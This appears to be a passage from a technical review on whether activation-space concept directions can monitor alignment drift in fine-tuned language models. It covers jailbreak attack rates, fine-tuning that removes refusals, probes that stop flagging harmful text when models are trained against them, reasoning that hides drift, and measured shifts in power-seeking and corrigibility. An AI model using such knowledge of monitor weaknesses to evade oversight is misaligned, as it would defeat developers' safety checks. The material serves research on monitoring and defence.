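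In a harsher test, fine-tuning with LoRA on ten harmful examples raised the attack rate of Llama 3.1 8B to between 69% and 75%, depending on the benchmark. With RefusalGuard the rate stayed at or below 2%. The penalty is not the only difference between the two methods in this test, because LoRA changes the weights. RepBend, which pushes a model's safe and unsafe activations apart, kept the rate between 10.5% and 14.5%. A model can evidently keep refusing most harmful requests even if its original geometry changes, provided training moves the activations in a helpful way.

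### Evidence that directions can last

Some training moves concept directions less than it did in these experiments. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with RLVR on 500 school maths problems and tracked 18 word concepts, such as addition, dollars and minutes. The average cosine drift stayed below 0.000007 at all five layers they examined, equivalent to a rotation of about a fifth of a degree.

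Tang and colleagues may have found so little drift partly because of what they measured. For each concept, they scale the activations of the positive examples to length 1 and average them, without subtracting any negative examples, so the resulting axis includes everything the positive examples share with other text. Suppose the positive examples average (100, 3, 4) and the negative ones (100, 0, 0), and training moves the positive average to (100, 4, −3). The mean difference turns by 90 degrees, but the axis drifts by only about 0.0025. That is still more than 350 times the drift they found, so the directions for these words probably did stay almost still.

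It is unclear how far this result extends, because the training was light, raising accuracy only from 51.2% to 53.6%, and the axis for a word such as "minute" may be much more stable than the axis for a trait such as honesty. The axes moved more when Tang and colleagues used a different kind of reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions about images. Drift reached about 0.026, or 13 degrees, in the last layer, while the axes in earlier layers stayed close to their starting positions.

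A concept's representation can change even when its axis is stable. In the last layer examined in the maths experiment, the examples of "minute" moved closer to their axis, with the largest cosine distance falling from 0.711 to 0.594. Cosine drift and the separation ratio don't measure spread within a class, which affects how many mistakes a detector makes. The largest distance is a fragile measure of that spread because it depends on only one of the 50 examples.

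A direction can also remain useful after its best location moves. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Llama 2 7B Chat that others had fine-tuned on medical text. The standard selection procedure, which tests how well each candidate direction controls refusal, chose layer 14 and the last prompt token in the base model, but layer 13 and the fifth token from the end in the medical model.

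Chhabra and colleagues then edited the medical model's weights to strengthen any output that already lay along a refusal direction. With h for a component's output and r for the direction, the edit has this effect:

h′ = h + α (r · h) r

The base model's direction and the refitted one were both tested at both layers. The table shows the success rates of two attacks, one that adds an optimised string of characters to the request and one that changes how the model's output words are selected.

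| Direction | Layer | Added characters | Altered word choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 31% | 18.4% |
| Base model's | 13 | 4% | 10.8% |
| Base model's | 14 | 20% | 11.6% |
| Refitted | 13 | 25% | 16.4% |
| Refitted | 14 | 27% | 18.6% |

The old direction worked best at the new layer. To find out why, Chhabra and colleagues measured how well each direction separated harmful from harmless requests, dividing the gap between the class means by the spread within the classes. Separation was lower in the medical model along all three directions they tested: the base model's, the refitted one, and a third fitted at layer 13 itself. The output along both refusal directions had also fallen by about a quarter, almost entirely because of changes in earlier layers. This looks more like shrinkage than rotation, and strengthening the old direction restores the weakened signal.

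The experiment leaves open whether refitting makes directions worse, because the refitted vector came from a different token. At the last token, where the model is about to begin its answer, the edit along this vector only weakly distinguished harmful from harmless requests. A direction refitted at the last token might have done better. The selection procedure also used only 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests for validation, so a move from layer 14 to layer 13 could be due to chance. The chosen layer or token changed in each of four other fine-tuned models, once from layer 31 to layer 21.

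Chhabra and colleagues then used the base model's direction in all five models, with a more selective version of the edit. For a Gemma 2 model fine-tuned on finance, the success rate of attacks with added characters fell from 66% to 1%. For the Llama 2 finance model, it fell only from 62% to 47%. The rate of false refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that old directions can survive further training. Its training method produces several refusal directions at different stages. In the final versions of three models, seven or eight of these directions were still significantly more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Adding one of them to a model's activations could still cause refusals. Four to six directions per model each reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80%, but only two or three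 reduced it to below 10%.

### Frozen or refitted directions

The main advantage of a frozen direction is that its scale doesn't change, so a developer can compare readings across checkpoints and training methods. When Nghiem and colleagues repeated their dangerous test runs with full fine-tuning, the shifts in the seven traits had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 with those under LoRA. They could make this comparison only because both sets of readings used the same directions.

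The disadvantage is that a frozen direction can stop separating the classes even when they remain just as distinct, as in the rotation example. The risk is greater when the detector is part of the training objective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that detectors kept fixed while a model was trained against them stopped flagging harmful text, though refitted detectors could still flag it.

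Refitting can find a concept that has moved, but it can also hide a change by adapting to it. After the translation in the example, a refitted detector would use the new threshold of −0.7, so an answer with a reading of 0, which used to count as dishonest, would now count as honest. This is the right correction if training only added a constant to every activation. But if the translation happened because the model's answers became less honest, the new threshold would accept answers that the old one correctly rejected. The activations alone don't show which of these happened, so someone has to grade the answers.

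A good score from a refitted direction is also weak evidence that the concept has survived, since differences in the prompts' wording can produce a good score on their own, as happened in Maruyama and Pace's nearly untrained model. The prompts can also make a concept that has survived look weaker. If fine-tuning teaches a model to ignore an instruction to lie, the "honest" and "dishonest" activations will become more alike, and the refitted direction will shrink even if the model still represents honesty as clearly as before.

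Both the frozen and the refitted direction are therefore worth computing, with the same prompts, layer and token position. If the frozen direction still ranks the cases well but its threshold fails, a translation of the activations is the likely cause, and a new threshold may be enough. If the frozen ranking gets worse while the refitted one stays good, the direction has probably rotated. If both rankings get worse, the classes have moved closer together or become more spread out, and refitting won't solve the problem.

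A small rotation after training may be sampling error. Tang and colleagues fitted pairs of axes for the same visual concept in the same model, using separate sets of images. The average cosine distance between the axes was 0.115 with 5 images in each set, 0.014 with 50 and 0.007 with 100. A developer who refits a direction on new examples could easily mistake a difference of this size for drift. Using the same prompts before and after training removes much of the error, and fitting the direction twice in the original model, on separate halves of the prompts, gives a rough estimate of the error's size.

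## Whether movement of a direction means behaviour has changed

A drift detector is useful only if a concept direction moves when the model's behaviour changes and stays still when it doesn't. Otherwise, developers get false alarms or miss real harm. Researchers disagree about how far either condition can be relied on. In controlled training experiments, directions and behaviour have changed closely together, but the connection was weak in a set of models that other people had fine-tuned and published.

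### Training runs in which both changed together

The best evidence for a connection comes from *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, the study in which SFT compressed several concept directions and RLVR mostly preserved them. The experimenters trained four Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on either maths or programming, using SFT, RLVR, and SFT with a penalty for changing the model's predictions. They measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, hallucination, sycophancy and power-seeking.

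SFT changed the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average and RLVR by 1.5. Each method had 60 results, covering 15 aspects in each of four models. The experimenters could show that the change was smaller than 5 points in 47 of the RLVR results but only 32 of the SFT results. SFT raised scores about as often as it lowered them. In the two models trained with the penalty, its strongest setting cut the average change from 4.7 points to 2.3.

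For seven concepts, the experimenters also correlated the separation ratio with the change in behaviour across trained checkpoints. The separation ratio is the length of the mean difference after training divided by its length before.

| Concept | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| Self-awareness | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
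| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotypes | 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.88 |
| Corrigibility | 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.85 |
| Coordination with other AI systems | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.82 |

The squared correlation is the share of variation that the two measures have in common. It is 90% for power-seeking and about a third for coordination.

A detector can use a negative correlation as easily as a positive one, so the negative signs don't weaken the case. The paper suggests that some directions may encode the absence of a behaviour, or that the behavioural score may run in the opposite direction to the separation. The second explanation seems more likely, because the ratio compares lengths, and swapping the positive and negative examples wouldn't change them. If training makes a model worse at distinguishing power-seeking answers from neutral ones, the separation falls, and a model that used to avoid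 power-seeking answers may start choosing more of them. If training makes a model worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, the separation and the refusal rate both fall. The same kind of damage then produces a negative correlation for power-seeking and a positive one for refusal. A developer would have to learn the sign for each concept from runs where the behaviour is known.

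Activations can also keep moving after behaviour has started to recover. In some SFT runs, sycophancy got worse early in training and then partly returned to its old level, while the model's activations kept moving further from the original ones. The experimenters suggest that early updates disturb many behaviours at once, and that later updates are more specific to the task and let some of those behaviours recover. A monitor that measured only distance from the original activations would have shown steadily increasing harm during the recovery.

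The correlations are based on fairly little data. There were about 20 checkpoints per concept, judging by the width of the confidence intervals, and the experimenters trained each combination of model, method and task only once. The checkpoints also come from methods that differ greatly in how much they change a model. If RLVR leaves both separation and behaviour almost unchanged and SFT changes both, the pooled correlation will be high even if separation is a poor guide to which of two SFT runs did more damage. A developer who always uses SFT needs to know the correlation among SFT runs alone.

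### Public models with similar directions and different safety

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, examined 20 models that others had fine-tuned from Llama and Qwen models and published on Hugging Face. The models had been adapted for purposes such as coding, calling software tools, filtering content and removing refusals. Han and Takahashi compared each one with the original developer's chat model on 15 benchmarks in four groups: harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, unnecessary refusals and general ability. The overall loss is the average over the four groups. They also extracted the refusal direction from both models at one middle layer and computed the cosine similarity between the two directions.

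The rank correlation between cosine and overall loss was −0.23 for the 12 models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and no stronger than about 0.3 in magnitude across all 20 models. The table shows six of the smaller models. Losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Fine-tuned model | Original family | Cosine | Overall loss | Loss on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
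| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | 0.18 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| code-instruct | Llama | 0.41 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | 0.71 | 0.9 | −18.5 |
| DynaGuard | Qwen | 0.92 | 10.1 | −0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | 0.97 | 13.8 | 13.5 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | 0.98 | −3.0 | −6.2 |

Sushi-Coder is the clearest example of a change in behaviour that the direction's movement did not reveal. Its refusal direction had barely turned, yet the model was much worse overall and much less safe. The separation ratio would not have revealed the change either, because harmful and harmless requests were still 95% as far apart as in the original model.

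The correlation is weak partly because the overall loss measures more than how a model handles harmful requests. DynaGuard handled harmful requests slightly better than its original model, and most of its loss came from refusing more harmless requests and scoring lower on general ability. There is little reason to expect a refusal direction to predict the results of a knowledge test. Han and Takahashi report scores on harmful requests for the 12 smaller models, and ranking the models by those scores alone strengthens the correlation from −0.23 to about −0.49. Among the eight models derived from Llama, it is about −0.83, as strong as the correlation for refusal in the controlled experiments.

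Among the four Qwen models, however, those with higher cosines tended to be less safe. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but even among these it would have been hard to choose a threshold, because any cosine threshold strict enough to flag Sushi-Coder would also have flagged Qwen3-1.7B-FC, which had become much safer.

The choice of layer can make the cosine meaningless. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests had a cosine of 1.00. The fine-tuning had changed only layers 48 to 63, but Han and Takahashi measured the direction at layer 28, where the activations could not have changed. For several models, choosing a different layer or averaging over more tokens shifted the cosine by about 0.5, even though the model and its behaviour were the same. Han and Takahashi conclude that refusal geometry shouldn't determine whether a company deploys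 a model.

### Similar rotation, opposite behaviour

Public models differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why a cosine misleads. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, varied one thing at a time. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in succession (writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions) and tried two ways of protecting safety. Both used the same 500 extra examples: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. One method trained the model to produce the responses in these examples, while the other trained it to match the original model's predictions on them.

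The table shows the cosine between the original and refitted refusal directions, and the share of harmful requests the model complied with, averaged over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral cosine | Mistral compliance | Llama cosine | Llama compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1 | 52.1% | 1 | 5.8% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Tasks and example answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
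| Tasks and original predictions | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Tasks and both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

Among the fine-tuned versions of Mistral, the one whose direction changed least complied with 46.7% of harmful requests, and the one whose direction changed most complied with 1.0%. The 46.7% figure is less damaging to drift detection than it looks, because the original Mistral already complied with 52.1%. Both the direction and the behaviour had changed little. Even a cosine similarity of 1 could show only that a model is as safe as it was before training, and it may have been unsafe then.

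Two other comparisons are stronger evidence that the cosine is an unreliable guide to behaviour. Training on tasks alone and training with example answers turned Mistral's direction by almost the same amount, but the first raised compliance by 17.5 points and the second lowered it by 51.1, so the cosine does not show which way behaviour has changed. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado combined the two protective methods, the direction stayed close to the original (cosine 0.960) while compliance fell by 45 points. A detector based on the cosine would have missed this change. The fall in compliance came with a rise in Mistral's refusals of difficult harmless requests, from 13.0% to 60.5%, which a developer would want to know about.

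A refitted direction may not control refusal. Removing the refusal direction from the original Llama eliminated 69% of its refusals on 60 harmful prompts. After the model was trained on example answers, removing its refitted direction eliminated only 6%, and results were similar across three random seeds. The refitted direction still separated the harmful and harmless prompts used to find it. Refusal may now depend on a different layer or on several directions, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested only one layer and one direction, so they can't tell which.

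### Movement without a visible change

Almost any fine-tuning moves a model's activations. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes 24 copies of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to show a different trait. For each copy, the experimenters averaged the shift in activations over 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarity, including pairs for opposite traits. A single axis common to all the copies accounted for about half the length of each shift. A monitor that responds to this axis mainly detects that someone has fine-tuned the model. For the same reason, Nghiem and colleagues compared reckless and safe answers to the same prompts when they tested trait-space monitoring.

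How much the weights change is also a poor guide to safety. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless multilingual data raised a measure of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 points. Random weight changes of the same size moved the measure by only 0.3 points in either direction, which is indistinguishable from no change, so the increase evidently depended more on what the model learned than on how much its weights changed.

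A model's internals can keep changing long after the behaviour they support has settled. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) tracked the neurons that a 1.5-billion-parameter model used for 169 Python constructs during pre-training. For 16 constructs whose next token is fixed by grammar, the model needed only the first 4% of training to predict about as well as it ever would. But the set of neurons it relied on for them was still changing when training ended at two trillion tokens. By then, removing the neurons that had mattered at 84 billion tokens did no more detectable harm than removing random ones. A monitor tied to the early neurons would have shown large drift even though the skill hadn't changed. Fine-tuning is much shorter than pre-training, so the runs developers want to monitor may show less of this turnover.

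Some movements look like false alarms only because the behavioural test missed a real change. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), the activations of three models reorganised considerably during fine-tuning while their refusal rates stayed at about 2% to 3%. The models had refused almost nothing to start with, so these rates had little room to fall. Their next-token probabilities, a finer measure of behaviour, did change.

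*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a more worrying example. Kaplan fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, from none to all. Kaplan then took internal readings with Nghiem and colleagues' published code, and separately tested whether the models sought more resources for themselves, accepted being stopped or modified, and refused harmful requests.

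In Llama, readings and behaviour moved together as the share of harmful advice in the training data rose. In Qwen, the readings moved just as steadily, but even at 75% harmful advice the model behaved like a copy trained only on correct advice. Anyone comparing the two measurements at that level would have concluded that the readings were wrong. Qwen's behaviour differed only at 90%.

Qwen writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama doesn't. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the behaviour of the same Qwen models shifted steadily with the harmful share, closely matching the readings. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift. Filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much as real reasoning did, so the effect can't come entirely from the model reconsidering its answer. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers,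 which makes deliberate concealment unlikely.

Kaplan's experiment covers two small models and one way of causing drift, but it changes what counts as a false alarm. A reading that matches no change in behaviour under the default settings may match one that appears when an operator shortens the model's reasoning to save money.

### Scores for the whole activation space

A developer can compare the overall arrangement of activations in two models rather than follow one direction. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) tested three scores that do this by running both models on the same texts.

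- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares how similar each text is to every other text in the two models. The few directions with the most variation dominate the result.
- **Procrustes distance** rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the mismatch that remains across all directions.
- **Shesha**, Raju's own score, lists the distance between every pair of texts in each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. Drift is 1 minus this correlation.

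In 23 pairs of base models and their instruction-tuned versions, drift averaged 12.9% by CKA and 25.1% by Shesha. The gap was widest in the Llama family, at 6.5% and 34.0%. Raju concludes that CKA isn't sensitive enough, because fine-tuning spreads small changes over many directions that have little effect on CKA. That conclusion needs some caution, since nobody knows how much these models really drifted, and the larger figure may not be the more accurate one. A test with artificial noise gives better evidence. Shesha reached a threshold of 5% drift at a lower noise level than CKA in 19 of 26 models and at the same level in the other seven, although the average difference was small.

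Procrustes distance had the opposite fault. Raju made small artificial LoRA changes to language models. When accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, Procrustes raised an alarm in 44% of cases (one of the paper's figures gives 38.7%), compared with 7.3% for each of the other scores, because it adds up tiny mismatches over thousands of directions. In the noise test, low noise left accuracy unchanged but produced drift of 7.6% by Procrustes, 1.2% by Shesha and 0.9% by CKA, so an alarm set at 5% would have gone off only for Procrustes.

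All three scores ranked the cases about equally well. In the noise test, their rank correlations with the loss of accuracy were between 0.92 and 0.94, and on the LoRA changes their AUROCs were between 0.987 and 0.990. When Raju set each threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, Procrustes detected 85.4% of the harmful changes, not far below Shesha's 90.2%. Most of the false alarms from Procrustes therefore came from a badly placed threshold.

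These tests measured losses of accuracy, mainly in classifying film reviews as positive or negative. A model can keep that ability and still become dangerous, so a low false-alarm rate here is weak evidence of safety. CKA and Procrustes also ignore any rotation of the whole activation space, because rotation leaves distances unchanged. A frozen concept direction could stop working after such a rotation even though both scores showed no drift.

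### Why the results disagree

A good correlation in the controlled experiments is evidence that a detector can work for a developer who repeats similar runs on the same model, but it is poor evidence that the detector would work on someone else's model. In the task-adaptation study, every run started from a chat model and used one of two datasets, and the experimenters measured each concept at a layer chosen for it. Little could move the direction without also changing the behaviour. The public models differed in their data, their training methods and which layers were trained, so the same cosine could arise in many ways.

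The studies also used different measures. The task-adaptation study used the length of the mean difference, while Han and Takahashi, like Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, relied mainly on its angle. A direction can lose half its length without turning, as in the earlier shrinkage example. But changing the measure doesn't make the refusal direction a good predictor of overall loss among public models. Across all 20 models in Han and Takahashi's panel, the separation ratio has a rank correlation of only about −0.27 with overall loss.

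Using several directions should help more than finding a better measure for one. If training Mistral on tasks alone turns the refusal direction as much as training it with example answers, no single number for that turn can distinguish the two models. Readings along other directions might, because the model trained with example answers had also become much less willing to help with harmless requests. Nghiem and colleagues found that a monitor using seven traits missed far fewer dangerous checkpoints than one using only the main axis. But they trained all the models themselves, so their result doesn't show that seven directions would be enough for the public models.

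Even a strong correlation may not be enough to raise an alarm about a single run. For refusal, a correlation of 0.81 means that predictions from the separation ratio have errors about 59% as large as the original spread in behaviour. If changes in refusal have a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, the errors have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The separation ratio would then be good for finding the worst few runs among many, but a developer who used it to judge whether one particular run had lost more than 5 points would often be wrong.

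A direct test would be to calibrate a monitor on controlled runs, fix its threshold, and apply it to several hundred public models made from the same original models. Experimenters would score safety separately from general ability and test reasoning models with and without their reasoning. If the miss rate and false positive rate stayed close to those in the controlled runs, developers could use the monitor to screen models they hadn't trained. If only its ranking of the models remained accurate, they could still use it to decide which models to test first.

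### False alarms when dangerous runs are rare

A monitor with low error rates may still give a developer mostly false alarms if few checkpoints are dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones, but 46% of the checkpoints in that test were dangerous, because the experimenters had chosen datasets meant to cause misalignment. Ordinary fine-tuning presumably produces dangerous checkpoints far less often.

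Suppose a company checks the final checkpoint of 10,000 fine-tuning runs, and 1% of them, or 100, are dangerous. The monitor flags 98 of these. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 safe ones, which is 198. Of the 296 alarms, only a third are real. In general, if p is the share of runs that are dangerous:

share of alarms that are real = 0.982p / (0.982p + 0.02(1 − p))

| Dangerous runs | Real alarms per 10,000 runs | False alarms per 10,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real |
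|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 4,517 | 108 | 98% |
| 10% | 982 | 180 | 85% |
| 2% | 196 | 196 | 50% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. It flags 2% of safe runs and nearly all dangerous ones, so false alarms outnumber real ones once fewer than about 2% of runs are dangerous.

Whether this matters depends on what the company does after an alarm. If it runs a behavioural test, the monitor is still useful. If 1% of models are dangerous, the company would test 296 models instead of 10,000 and find 98 of the 100 dangerous ones. If it automatically stopped the run or deleted the model after each alarm, it would lose about two safe models for every dangerous one, and its staff would probably soon start ignoring the monitor.

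The company also can't be sure that its own false positive rate is 2%. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so the monitor raised none in the 12 runs that stayed safe. Even if the true rate were 22% of safe runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarm in 12 independent runs.

If one fine-tuning run in a thousand is dangerous, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be real. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher, a developer would need almost 3,000 independent safe runs without a false alarm. Developers are unlikely to fine-tune that many models just to calibrate a monitor, but a company that fine-tunes models for many customers could collect the evidence as it worked, provided it also tested a sample of the runs that the monitor passed.
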